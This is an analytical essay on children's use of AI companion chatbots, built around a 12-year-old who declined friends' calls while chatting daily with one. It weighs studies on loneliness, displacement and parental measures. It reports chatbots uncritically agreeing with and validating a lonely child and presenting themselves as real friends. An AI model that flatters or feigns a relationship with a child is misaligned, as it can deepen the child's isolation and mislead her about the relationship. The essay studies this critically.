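The story shows that validation alone doesn't separate a worrying case from a welcome one. Repasky objected to a chatbot that "understood" and agreed with her daughter, while Amber Johnson was happy with one that validated hers. Johnson knew about the conversations and had a rough idea of what the chatbot said. Still, parents who buy a phone with a built-in chatbot are likely to approve of the chatbot, and their approval doesn't establish that it helps. Taylee also said she sometimes forgot Troodi wasn't a real person, which might have alarmed another parent.

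### From "it agreed with her" to "it harmed her"

Readers of Madelyn's story may pass straight from the chatbot's agreement to the conclusion that it harmed her. The argument needs at least four premises:

1. The chatbot agreed with Madelyn.
2. It agreed with judgments that someone who cared about her would have questioned.
3. Its agreement changed what she believed or how she treated other people.
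4. That change left her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

The mother's account supports the claim that the chatbot agreed with Madelyn. Without the chat history, nobody can rule out that a worried parent mistook a few sympathetic replies for agreement, but the 2026 measurements make her description entirely believable.

Nothing published shows what the chatbot agreed with. Many of a child's opinions need no challenge, such as that math homework is boring or that being lonely is miserable. But agreement can be harmful even when it isn't flattering. If a lonely child wrote that nobody liked her, a chatbot that agreed would be confirming a possibly false belief that a caring adult would want to question. There is no report that Madelyn wrote anything like this, and her friends were calling her on FaceTime, which would have been a good reason to doubt it.

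Research on adults gives some support to the claim that the chatbot's agreement changed Madelyn, but none of it is about her. The experiments on conviction and repair involved people in a conflict, and the summary mentions no quarrel between Madelyn and her friends. She did decline their calls, but to attribute that to the chatbot's agreement, one would have to know that she used to answer them and that she stopped because the chatbot agreed with her, not because she was enjoying the chat or didn't feel like talking.

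It is unclear from the summary whether Madelyn ended up worse off. She may have been lonely already and found some comfort in the chatbot. It could also have harmed her while comforting her, since comfort and harm went together for the girls in Rose's study. That harm might take months to appear, and only a record of how she was doing over those months could show it.

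## Loneliness and the declined calls from friends

Repasky said her daughter was lonely and turned down FaceTime calls from friends. The calls may not have offered the kind of contact she wanted. A girl can have friends who call her and still have nobody she would tell about a bad day. She can also miss her friends but dread talking to them.

### Three readings of the calls

Displacement means that chatbot use replaces time or closeness with people. On this reading, a child who used to answer her friends' calls finds the chatbot easier, picks up less often, hears less about what her friends are doing and grows lonelier as a result.

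Compensation means that the child was lonely first and talks to a chatbot to make up for it.

The declined calls and the chats could also share a cause. A child in low spirits may find a video call tiring and a chatbot undemanding, and she might have stopped answering her friends even without the app. Similarly, a girl who has quarreled with her friends might avoid their calls and tell a chatbot about the quarrel.

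These readings predict different things about a child:

| | Displacement | Compensation | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | She answered calls and was less lonely | She was already lonely | Low mood or trouble with friends had begun |
| When she chats more | Her contact with friends falls afterwards | She had just become lonelier | Her mood or the quarrel has got worse |
| Without the chatbot | She answers more calls and feels less lonely | The gap remains and may feel wider | She still avoids calls, and perhaps other things she used to enjoy |

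The declined calls are the best reported evidence for displacement. Friends called Madelyn, and by her mother's account she stayed with the chatbot. This is hard to explain by simple compensation, because a child who talks to a chatbot only because she lacks company should answer when a friend calls. Compensation remains possible if the calls didn't offer what she was missing. A girl on a group call, for example, may only listen while her friends talk about a party.

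Low mood could equally well have led Madelyn both to use the chatbot and to decline the calls, since people in low spirits often withdraw from their friends. The summary of the Journal's article reports neither low mood nor a quarrel in her case.

Madelyn's loneliness fits every reading equally well, because each ends with a lonely child talking to a chatbot. The readings differ in what came first, and the summary gives no dates. Knowing whether she answered her friends' calls before she found the chatbot would be more useful than anything in the chats.

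### When calls and chats share an allowance

FaceTime runs on the same iPad as the chatbot. If Madelyn's "daily iPad time" was a fixed allowance, as the phrase suggests, then video calls used up time she could have spent with the chatbot. A child with an hour, for example, would have 40 minutes left for the chatbot after a 20-minute call from a friend. Without a limit, she could take the call and go back to the chatbot afterwards, so declining it would be better evidence of which she preferred. With a limit, she might decline the same call to finish a level of a game, and few parents would conclude that the game had replaced her friends.

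An allowance therefore makes it almost certain that one activity will take some time from another, whatever the child does on the device. It doesn't follow that the child will become less close to her friends. Two girls who eat lunch together every day lose little when one of them doesn't pick up at half past five, but if they go to different schools, the calls may be most of the friendship.

Most children probably don't use chatbots enough to crowd out much else. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux et al., 2026) analyzed what 3,363 American children and teenagers typed into AI apps, as recorded by the optional keyboard of a parental monitoring app. Half of them used AI apps on four days or fewer, and they typically sent an app about six messages on a day they used it. The researchers counted each child's use of one app on one day as a unit, and found friend-like conversation in 6% of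 these units.

Six messages can't take much time away from a friend, but the heaviest users were far above the average. One child used AI apps on 247 days, and a daily habit like Madelyn's is also well above average. The sample consisted of children whose parents had installed monitoring software, and they may differ from other children.

Teenagers' own accounts also suggest that few have swapped their friends for a chatbot. Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions* summarizes a Common Sense Media survey of 13-to-17-year-olds, in which 80% of those who used AI companions said they spent more time with real friends than with the companions. The companions could still be displacing some time with friends, since a teenager who has gone from seeing friends ten hours a week to six could give the same answer. In the same survey, a third of users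 had chosen to discuss something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a person. That comes closer to showing that the companions displace emotional closeness, though these teenagers might not otherwise have told anyone.

### Why an association cannot decide

Loneliness and chatbot use can go together even if the chatbot does no harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose 200 of 1,000 children are lonely, and 40% of the lonely children and 10% of the others use a chatbot for company. Then 80 lonely children and 80 others use one, so half of the users are lonely, compared with 120 of the 840 non-users, or 14%.

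Lonely children were more likely to look for a chatbot. A newspaper could therefore truthfully report that children who use chatbots for company are more than three times as likely to be lonely, even though the chatbot harmed nobody.

The same figures could also arise in other ways. If only 143 children were lonely at first, and 160 took up chatbots for reasons unrelated to loneliness, about 23 of the 160 would already have been lonely. If the chatbots then made another 57 of them lonely, a survey would again find 80 lonely users.

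The chatbot could even have made some children less lonely. Suppose 220 children were lonely at first, and 100 of them started using a chatbot, along with 60 who weren't lonely. If the chats relieved the loneliness of 20 children, the survey would again find 80 lonely users.

| Effect of the chatbot | Users lonely at first | Users lonely at the survey | Non-users lonely at the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
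| None | 80 of 160 | 80 of 160 | 120 of 840 |
| Harm | 23 of 160 | 80 of 160 | 120 of 840 |
| Help | 100 of 160 | 80 of 160 | 120 of 840 |

A cross-sectional study measures everything once, so it gives researchers only the last two columns. Surveying a million children would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't fill in the missing column. To fill it in, researchers have to measure the same children earlier or randomly choose who gets a chatbot.

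### Surveys taken once

The largest study of children, the University of Ottawa survey of Ontario students, is cross-sectional. Of the students who had asked a chatbot for emotional support or relationship advice, 57.7% met the criteria for serious emotional problems, about twice the rate among other students (29.2%). After the researchers accounted for demographics, loneliness, students' sense of mattering to others and their use of AI for schoolwork, the problems were only 26% more common among those who had sought this help.

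A common cause would produce a drop like that, since much of the gap came from other differences between the two groups. But displacement could produce it too. If chatbots made some students lonelier, and loneliness then harmed their mental health, adjusting for loneliness would remove part of that harm from the estimate, so the 26% could be too low. It could also be too high, because the researchers may not have measured everything that both distresses children and leads them to chatbots, such as bullying or a divorce.

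The university's account mentions questions about loneliness and mattering but none about how often students saw or called their friends. The survey therefore can't show whether the students who used chatbots were turning friends down.

Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at UNC, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest that children with worse mental health might seek out AI for help, and that using it may then make their problems worse. Her team's study of middle schoolers in one state is awaiting publication and may be the survey in the Journal's article.

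In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested compensation and displacement more directly, though only in adults. They surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and 237 of them also shared their chat histories. Participants reported how many relatives and friends they felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters. This question is relevant to Madelyn, who is lonely even though her friends keep calling, because a friend who calls isn't necessarily one she can confide in.

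People with fewer confidants were more likely to say that companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, as we would expect if people use chatbots to compensate for a lack of confidants. They were also more willing to tell chatbots personal things. But the link with companionship was weak. The number of confidants, together with age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the app, explained only about 3% of the variation in who used chatbots mainly for company. Single people were slightly less likely than others to use chatbots mainly for company, although they might seem to have the most to compensate for.

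It is harder to tell whether the chatbots made up for a lack of friends. Participants who used them for company had lower well-being, on a score that combined life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, social support and belonging. If chatbots could stand in for friends, this difference should have been smaller among people with few confidants. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this and concluded that any effect was too small to matter. But the margin of error around their estimate looks wide enough to allow a modest benefit.

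Zhang and colleagues also found some support for what they call social substitution, which is close to displacement. People with more confidants had higher well-being, but this advantage was smaller among heavy chatbot users. The researchers suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefits of human friendship.

The same result can also be read as a sign that heavy use compensates for having few confidants. Heavy use was associated with higher well-being overall, and the association was stronger for people with small networks (roughly 0.36 on the study's standardized scale) than for those with large ones (roughly 0.14). But the analysis counted use for every purpose, including entertainment, so neither reading is specifically about people who befriend a chatbot.

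The finding that seems most relevant to a daily user like Madelyn depends on how the researchers defined companionship use. Among people who named companionship as their main use, about 12% of the sample, heavier users had especially low well-being. The researchers also identified companionship use from the words people chose to describe their favorite chatbot, such as "friend" or "partner". In that larger group, 51% of the sample, heavier users did not have especially low well-being.

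Some participants said that chatbots had eased their loneliness, while others described becoming dependent or withdrawing from people. Zhang and colleagues suggest a loop in which loneliness leads people to chatbots and heavy reliance on them then displaces human contact. Compensation and displacement would then be stages of the same loop, and a parent who noticed only the later stage would see a child ignoring her friends. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) similarly describes earlier research as showing that companions can ease loneliness for a while, but that heavy, emotionally dependent use can displace human contact, particularly for people who already lack support.

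### Studies that followed people over time

A longitudinal study, which measures the same people repeatedly, can show whether changes in chatbot use come before or after changes in loneliness. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science* in 2026, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness.

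On a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness, which is consistent with displacement. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, which is consistent with compensation, but chatbot use didn't reliably predict a later loss of connection.

One could trust the broader measure more, since an answer to a single question can depend on how someone's week has gone. But the researchers describe the broader measure as more stable, and a score that hardly changes in a year may miss a real decline. The two may also measure different things. Someone who keeps all her friends but feels close to none of them could become more emotionally isolated without losing much connection overall. A girl who feels lonely even though her friends call her could be in that position.

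The researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. They tested several measures in two directions, so some patterns could have appeared by chance. The order of events also doesn't rule out a common cause. Someone who loses a job in March may, because of that loss, chat more in April and feel lonelier by June.

Random assignment deals with that problem because people who are already unhappy are no more likely to be put in one group than another. Fang, Liu and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a four-week randomized trial with 981 adults, whose average age was 40, for *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics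 or anything they liked.

People in the trial who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and socialized less, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. This is the trial's best-known result, and it seems to support displacement. But participants chose how long to chat, so on this point the trial is no better than a longitudinal survey. Someone having a bad fortnight could have chatted longer and seen fewer people because of it.

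The randomized part of the trial had more mixed results. People assigned to personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, ended slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Both differences faded among those who chatted longest.

Across the whole trial, loneliness and socializing fell slightly. Everyone had a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot caused these changes or something else did, such as seasonal changes in people's habits. A separate experiment in which people gave up AI for two weeks is closer to what Repasky did.

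Participants also rated the chatbot at the end. Those who saw it as a friend socialized less with people, but those who thought it showed concern for their feelings socialized more. These correlations are exploratory, but they are evidence against the idea that feeling understood by a chatbot must draw someone away from friends.

Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. A child who spends all her screen time with a chatbot may well exceed that. This trial, the 12-month study and the Character.AI survey also included no children. Applying the trial to Madelyn would therefore mean extrapolating to a younger person and probably to heavier use.

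### What friends learn from falling out

Some researchers worry more about what a child fails to learn than about how lonely she feels now. Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* describes an article in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* by Thao Ha, a psychologist at the university, and colleagues, two of whom are high school students. The article, announced in June 2026, uses the term "relational displacement" for adolescents substituting AI interactions for conversations with other people.

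The concern is that adolescents may miss out on practice in managing their emotions, resolving conflicts, seeing another person's point of view and setting boundaries. They learn much of this from emotionally charged moments with friends, partners and family.

If a girl repeats something her friend told her in private, the friend may stop speaking to her. To mend the friendship, the girl has to notice that something is wrong, find out what it is, listen to how her friend felt and admit what she did. She may then wait a day or two without knowing whether her friend has forgiven her. The friend has to say what hurt and decide whether to trust her again. If they make up, both have some evidence that a friendship can survive a quarrel.

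A chatbot has no feelings for a child to hurt, so it never needs a real apology, and if a conversation goes badly she can close it and start another. She could ask it how to apologize to a friend, but she would still have to make the apology herself.

On this account, the number of declined calls matters less than what the calls were for. A child could lose more by avoiding one awkward talk with a friend than by missing ten chats about a television show. Young people who advised the team gave the example of someone seeking validation from a chatbot after an argument with a partner. They also mentioned asking AI for homework help instead of asking a classmate. Most surveys treat homework help as a separate and more harmless use, but a call about homework may lead two 12-year-olds to talk about other things.

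Ha and colleagues also describe "maladaptive relational learning", in which young people come to expect from friends what they get from a chatbot. Chatbots usually reply at once and often validate the user. To a child used to this, a friend who answers two hours later and wants to talk about her own day might seem like a bad friend. The child would then enjoy calls from friends less, which would give her another reason to decline them.

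The argument is plausible, but Ha and colleagues did not measure whether adolescents who talk to chatbots have worse friendships or weaker social skills. It needs several things to be true:

- Chatbot conversations replace difficult conversations with people instead of adding to them.
- The lost practice matters, even though a school day supplies plenty of disagreements.
- Weaker skills later leave the child lonelier or more distressed.

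The closest measured result comes from Cheng's experiments, in which adults were less willing to repair a conflict after an agreeable chat than after a critical one. That effect followed a single conversation, so it is limited evidence about how chatbots affect someone learning to be a friend over years.

Better evidence may come from a study that Ha is leading. According to Arizona State University, the researchers are recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners and will follow them for 18 months using data from their mobile devices. The study should show when digital interactions help or harm relationships, though it will provide less evidence about friendships between 12-year-olds.

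### A child with no one else

If a child has no friends to call, an hour with a chatbot may displace television or lying on her bed rather than time with friends. She also misses no practice at making up after quarrels, because she has no friends to quarrel with.

Some young people turn to chatbots partly because other help is hard to get. Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026) cites a nationally representative study in which about one in eight young people with mental health struggles had discussed them with generative AI. Those who faced barriers to care were the most likely to do so. Ha and colleagues accept that AI may help teenagers who are rural, disabled or LGBTQIA+, or who have little access to counseling. One teenager told them AI is "cheaper than a therapist".

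Using a chatbot because nothing better is available doesn't show that it helps. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) cites research in which AI companions reduced loneliness, in some cases by prompting people to socialize. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) notes that users who report strong support from a chatbot are often already unusually lonely. They may be sincerely grateful for the chatbot and still be lonely, which would also fit the lack of any clear compensating benefit among the adults in Zhang's study.

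The children with the most to gain may also face the most risk. AACAP's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a guide for parents from an association of child psychiatrists, warns that teenagers with anxiety or depression may be especially vulnerable to the risks of AI companions. If so, a common cause and displacement could both contribute to a child's withdrawal. Low mood might lead her both to ignore her friends and to try a chatbot, which might then keep her from them longer than the mood alone would have.

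Friends were calling Madelyn, so she had a chance at company and is not a clear example of a child with no one else. She may still have felt that she had nobody to confide in.

### Practicing for a real conversation

A chatbot could also help a child get back in touch with her friends. Social practice was one of 11 themes that Maheux and colleagues found in what young people typed to AI apps. In a hypothetical case, a girl who has ignored calls for a week may be too embarrassed to answer the next one. She could ask a chatbot what to say, and it might suggest texting "sorry i've been quiet, can i call you tomorrow?"

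Chatbots sometimes encourage people to spend time with others. Fang and colleagues used an automated classifier to label ChatGPT's messages in their trial. On average, 23% of its text messages reminded users of the value of human connection, and 15% suggested a social activity. But such reminders are easy to ignore, and the participants socialized slightly less by the end of the month.

Practice with a chatbot may also be too easy. A child can rehearse an apology with a program that accepts it at once, then find that her friend is still angry. Asking the chatbot to play an angry friend would be more useful, but she would have to want harder practice.

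Maheux and colleagues could see what children typed but not how the chatbots replied, and they couldn't tell from the keyboard data whether children went on to have the conversations they rehearsed. If rehearsal works, it should eventually lead to more contact with friends. Madelyn's mother said her daughter was still declining calls, so if any of Madelyn's chats were practice for talking to her friends, they had not yet led to more contact.

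## Cutting internet access and arranging meetups

Repasky took two measures. She removed the chatbot by cutting off internet access, and she arranged for her daughter to meet people in person.

Cutting internet access makes most sense if the chatbot was taking the place of Madelyn's friends (displacement), because it frees her time and gives her a reason to look for company. If she was using the chatbot to fill a gap that already existed (compensation), cutting access takes away a comfort and leaves the gap. The meetups are meant to fill that gap with company that doesn't depend on her picking up a call, but they will only do so if they offer what she was missing.

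### Why one family cannot separate the two

To find out which measure mattered, someone would have to compare four situations:

| | No arranged meetups | Arranged meetups |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot available | Before Repasky stepped in | Replacement only |
| Chatbot gone | Removal only | After Repasky stepped in |

A family that cuts internet access and arranges meetups at the same time doesn't find out what either measure would do alone. If the child cheers up, either one could be responsible, or they might work only in combination. For example, a girl may agree to spend Saturday at a friend's house because she has nothing to do at home, then enjoy it because of the friend.

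Parents also tend to act when a child seems at her worst, and the worst weeks often pass whatever the parents do. A mother who organizes meetups is giving her daughter more attention, which could help by itself. The summary of the Journal's article doesn't report how Madelyn fared, so there isn't yet a result to explain.

Cutting a child's internet access normally ends her FaceTime calls with friends as well as her access to the chatbot, so the meetups had to replace those calls too. An afternoon together may be worth more than several short calls, but it might happen only once a week, and friends couldn't tell her on Tuesday evening who is sitting where at lunch on Wednesday. Children also make plans by message, so a girl who is offline may hear about them late. An ordinary phone would solve part of this by letting her call her friends.

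### Two weeks without AI assistants

The best evidence on taking away AI access comes from a Stanford-led randomized experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days. The other 319, the control group, were assigned to give them up for one day, which made it harder for them to guess what the study was about. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

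The table gives the differences between the two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much people ordinarily vary.

| Outcome | Two-week group compared with one-day group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.10 lower | Yes |
| Sense of social support | 0.10 higher | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | 0.18 higher | Yes |
| Daily social interactions | 0.15 higher | Yes |
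| Daily time spent socializing | 0.13 higher | No |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 higher | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | 0.16 lower | Yes |

The gap in time spent socializing widened significantly over the two weeks. There was no reliable change in mood, general well-being or working hours.

These are small effects. A fall of 0.10 standard deviations would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Dolan (2026) points out in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* that the team designed the study to detect differences of 0.30 or more. When a study of that size detects a much smaller effect, the estimate is more likely than usual to be too high. Zhao and colleagues also departed from the analysis they had registered in advance. They report that the planned method gave results similar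 in size and direction, which leaves open whether those results were statistically significant.

Another weakness is that about 26% of the control group dropped out before the two weeks ended, compared with 14% of the group asked to take a two-week break. The bonuses may explain the gap, because the full two-week break earned $80 and the control group's one-day break earned $5.71. The researchers adjusted for the dropouts, but they could only account for differences they had measured.

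Participants' written answers suggest how the break might have worked. Some participants asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead of consulting an AI. But participants mentioned turning to people like this in only 7.7% of the answers, and they reported little or no change in their social lives in 42.3%.

The lasting drop in loneliness is harder to explain. Two weeks after the break, people in the two-week group reported using AI less than the control group did, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no reliable difference. They may have kept up new habits, such as asking a colleague first. They also knew they had taken a break, and people who expect a break to help may report feeling less lonely afterwards.

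### From paid volunteers to a lonely 12-year-old

Zhao's participants were adults who mostly used ChatGPT to get things done. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared. Most of them lost a tool when they gave up ChatGPT, whereas Madelyn lost a chatbot that her mother described as understanding her.

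That difference could change the result in either direction. A child who spends all her screen time with a chatbot would get more time back than someone who uses one to draft emails. But telling a sister about a miserable lunch is harder than asking her for a recipe, so a child who has been confiding in a chatbot may confide in nobody once it's gone.

The volunteers had also agreed to stop using AI. The researchers excluded anyone unwilling to give it up for $40 a week, which probably ruled out the people most attached to it. A 12-year-old whose mother cuts off the internet hasn't agreed to it, and she may be angry as well as lonely.

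The experiment removed less than Repasky did. Its participants could still message friends, join video calls and look up film times. The result is better evidence for blocking chatbots than for cutting off the internet, because some of the extra contact may have depended on tools that a child without internet wouldn't have.

### Whether company is enough

Psychologists have tested many programs for reducing loneliness. They distinguish programs that bring people together, as Repasky's meetups do, from those that teach social skills, provide support from others, or work on how people interpret social situations.

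The main review of loneliness programs for young people is a 2021 meta-analysis of 39 studies by Alice Eccles and Pamela Qualter. They found that such programs can reduce loneliness. But most of the programs had selected young people for being at risk, for example because of a health problem, and few had selected them for being lonely. The studies also didn't separate passing loneliness from chronic loneliness, which lasts for years. Eccles and Qualter recommended general help for passing loneliness and more targeted help for chronic loneliness. It would be useful to know which kind Madelyn had, since a few good meetups might not be enough if her loneliness was chronic.

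Christopher Masi and colleagues compared the approaches in a 2011 meta-analysis. In randomized trials, programs that mainly gave people more opportunities for contact had almost no effect on loneliness (0.06 standard deviations), and social skills training did no better. Programs that tried to change people's expectations of others reduced loneliness by about 0.60 standard deviations. However, only a few trials tested that approach, and most participants across the review were adults.

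Lonely people often expect rejection and notice signs of it that others would miss. Suppose a girl at a meetup sees two friends laughing together and decides they are laughing at her. She goes quiet, the friends leave her alone, and she comes home more convinced that nobody likes her. More meetups would give her more chances to reach the same conclusion. It would help more to change her expectations, for example by asking her afterwards what else the friends could have been laughing about.

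The two-week trial in which a supportive chatbot did no better than a daily journal entry is more encouraging about contact alone. Of the three groups in the trial, which involved nearly 300 first-semester students, only the one that texted a stranger in the same year became measurably less lonely, according to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), a blog post on the trial. Nobody taught that group social skills. But new students have an unusual advantage because almost everyone around them is looking for friends. By seventh grade, many groups of friends have already formed.

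Madelyn's position was different because she already had friends who called. If she lacked someone to confide in, more time in a group wouldn't necessarily give her one. KEYT, a California news station, describes a Rithm Project study in which some young people used AI as a substitute for human contact because they felt unable to take their problems to those around them. One 24-year-old had stopped using it for a while, then went back after noticing that the people he talked to were tired of hearing him complain about the same thing. Kashyap Rajesh, a student who consulted on the report, said that isolation isn't necessarily what drives risky use.

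How parents set up a meetup may therefore matter as much as how many they arrange. A child has a better chance of a private conversation during an afternoon with one friend than at a party of eight. An activity such as baking also helps because it gives them something to do when they run out of things to say. The tip sheet *Child Loneliness in the Digital Age*, from the research nonprofit Children and Screens, recommends that parents help schedule time in person and role-play social conversations with children who find them difficult. For example, a mother could play the friend whose calls her daughter has been ignoring.

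Parents should limit their role in these meetups. Jon Haidt and Zach Rausch, who campaign for childhoods with less technology, write on After Babel that children need "lots of time with friends in-person, without screens, and without adults." A lonely child may start with a meetup her mother arranges, but it would be a better sign if she arranged the next one herself.

### Rules and conversations

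Parental mediation is researchers' term for what parents do about their children's media use. Restrictive mediation means imposing limits and bans, and active mediation means talking with a child about what she uses and why. Cutting off the internet is among the most restrictive forms. The summary doesn't cover whether Repasky also talked with Madelyn about the chatbot.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Liang Chen and Jingyuan Shi found that restriction was the more promising way to cut the time children spent on media, while active mediation and using media together did more to reduce risks. An earlier meta-analysis of 57 studies, by Kevin Collier and colleagues, found only weak links between parental mediation and outcomes such as aggression and substance use. These studies mostly concerned television, games and the ordinary internet. Many were also one-time surveys, which can't show whether a strict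 rule caused a problem or was a parent's response to it.

A rule's effect also depends on how a parent explains it. In research on 10-to-14-year-olds published in 2013, Patti Valkenburg and colleagues distinguished restriction that children found controlling from restriction that parents explained while taking some account of the child's view. Controlling restriction was associated with more family conflict. A parent who removes a chatbot can still explain why and listen to the child's view.

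The conversation can also help a parent work out what a lonely child is missing. If a mother asks what her daughter liked about the chatbot, the girl might say that it never laughed at her, which suggests trouble with friends. Or she might say that it was there at bedtime, which suggests that someone should sit with her for ten minutes at night, something a meetup wouldn't provide.

### The worry about secrecy

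Critics often object that bans teach children to hide things. If a mother cuts off her daughter's internet access after finding out about a chatbot, the girl may use one on a friend's phone and keep it secret.

In RAND's November 2025 survey, 63% of the young people who had used chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody. This seems to support the objection, but the survey didn't test the effect of bans, and *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), the paper that reports the figure, doesn't compare families with bans to families without them. Some of the young people may have feared losing access, while others may have considered their chatbot use private, like a diary or an internet search about acne.

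The sample is also a poor match for Madelyn. Its 1,009 participants were aged 12 to 21, with a median age of 17, and the odds of having sought such advice were 3.65 times as high for 18-to-21-year-olds as for 12-to-14-year-olds. Only about 190 participants had sought it, and few of them can have been 12. A 20-year-old who doesn't tell her parents about a chatbot isn't evading a household rule. A child who talks to a chatbot for company may not think of it as mental health advice.

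A teenager who told the polling company YouGov why young people keep quiet offers better support for the objection. GeekWire described this silence as "a calculation about what adults would do." If so, a parent's reaction the first time a child confides in them affects whether the child will do it again. This is one person's explanation, but it is plausible.

A proper test of the objection would follow families over time and compare how much children hid before and after a ban. Until then, the risk of secrecy is a good reason to explain a ban and to avoid punishing a child for telling the truth. It is a weaker reason to leave a 12-year-old alone with a chatbot, since children without a ban can keep secrets too.

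After a mother in Washington State found disturbing chats with a Character.AI chatbot on her 11-year-old daughter's phone, she acted normally around the girl for several days to avoid causing her distress or shame, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Those chats included explicit and threatening messages, and nothing published suggests that Madelyn's were like that. But shame is a risk in milder cases too, because a lonely girl may find it humiliating to learn that her mother knows she treated a program as a friend.

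### Age limits and how children get past them

For many products, a parent of a 12-year-old could say no by pointing to the company's own rules. Most of the popular apps set their minimum age at 13, largely because American privacy law requires a parent's consent before companies collect data from younger children. The rules had begun to diverge by the end of 2025:

- OpenAI required ChatGPT users to be at least 13, and to have a parent's permission if they were under 18.
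- Google had begun letting parents turn on Gemini for children under 13 through supervised accounts.
- Character.AI had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.
- Anthropic required users of Claude to be 18.

A 12-year-old could therefore be breaking the rules on one app and following them on another.

Many children ignore such limits. *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that 47% of minors in a survey by the child-safety nonprofit Thorn used apps, websites or platforms despite being under the required age of 13. That figure is probably a share of the under-13s, because the survey covered ages 9 to 17 and children under 13 would make up only about 44% of a sample spread evenly across those ages. The figure also includes social media and other services, so the rate for chatbots alone could be higher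 or lower.

NPR reported that nearly half of 9-to-12-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion, but some of them will have used a parent's account or a product open to their age, so the figure doesn't measure rule-breaking. Common Sense Media found the age restrictions on several popular AI companions ineffective and recommended that no minor use these companions, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Teens say they are turning to AI for friendship*. Columbia Gorge News reports that teenagers told Arizona State University researchers something similar about age verification. Where an app only asks for a date of birth, a child can enter a different year.

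### Blocking less than the whole internet

Parents have several options between doing nothing and cutting off the home's internet. Only some of them let a child still talk to her friends, which is the main thing a lonely child needs to keep.

| Measure | Can friends still call on FaceTime? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off the internet | Normally not | Takes away homework sites and messages too |
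| Blocking one chatbot | Yes | She can switch to another |
| Requiring approval for downloads | Yes | Doesn't cover chatbots on websites or in apps she already has |
| Limiting daily screen time | Only within the limit, unless calls are exempt | She may spend all of it on the chatbot |
| Allowing use only in shared rooms | Yes | Somebody has to be there |
| Looking through chats together | Yes | She may delete some first, or resent it |

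To block one app, a parent has to know which one is the problem. Newser's *She Thought a Predator Was After Her Girl. It Was a Chatbot* (2025) recounts how the mother in Washington State at first blamed the social media apps her daughter had downloaded without permission, and found the chatbot only after looking further. Michigan Medicine's *More teens are using AI* recommends controls on downloads to stop children from setting up chatbot accounts. Parents who use those controls also need to block chatbot websites, since many chatbots also run in a browser.

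Apple's Screen Time settings let a parent restrict apps and websites while leaving FaceTime available. For a child in Madelyn's position, this would have kept calls possible and could have helped explain why she declined them. If she had declined calls because they used up her iPad time, she should have started answering once they no longer counted toward it. If she still didn't answer with the chatbot blocked, her mother would have had reason to suspect a quarrel or low spirits.

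Parental controls inside chatbots are less useful at this age. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced controls for ChatGPT that let parents link accounts, set quiet hours and turn off features such as memory, but they are for teenagers aged 13 and over.

Chatbots may also change. In October 2026, New York passed a law that, starting in 2027, will stop chatbots from suggesting to children that they are real people with emotions or an actual relationship with the child. The law addresses the kind of sentences that made the relational chatbot in Kim's experiment feel close, such as its promise to have the student's back, but it wouldn't get a 12-year-old to answer the phone.

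### What pediatricians advise

Parga-Belinkie suggests in *How AI Chatbots Affect Kids*, the American Academy of Pediatrics' guide for parents, that they start by calmly asking which chatbots a child uses and whether she uses them for fun or friendship, then look through the chats with her. Parga-Belinkie also recommends that younger children use AI in a common area and that parents reassure them this isn't spying. Parga-Belinkie accepts that children can use AI safely and doesn't tell parents to cut off the internet. Şerife Tekin, one of six experts PolitiFact consulted, also thought some use was okay within boundaries.

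Parga-Belinkie also recommends using times when a child may talk without feeling questioned, such as car rides and the hour after school. This part of the advice best suits a lonely child, because if a chatbot had been listening to her every day, she now needs someone else to listen.

If a child seems withdrawn and prefers chatbots to people, the guide advises talking with her doctor and mentions therapy and other ways to build social skills. Repasky described something close to a preference for the chatbot over friends. The University of Ottawa's researchers also see emotional use of AI as a possible sign of distress, and taking away the iPad would not treat any distress behind it.

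The academy's advice is expert opinion, and its guide cites no trial in which parents followed it. Calm questions are unlikely to do harm, but a child may answer them politely and go back to the chatbot. Parents who have tried talking for a month could reasonably decide to block the chatbot.

### Chelsea Redeker's iPads

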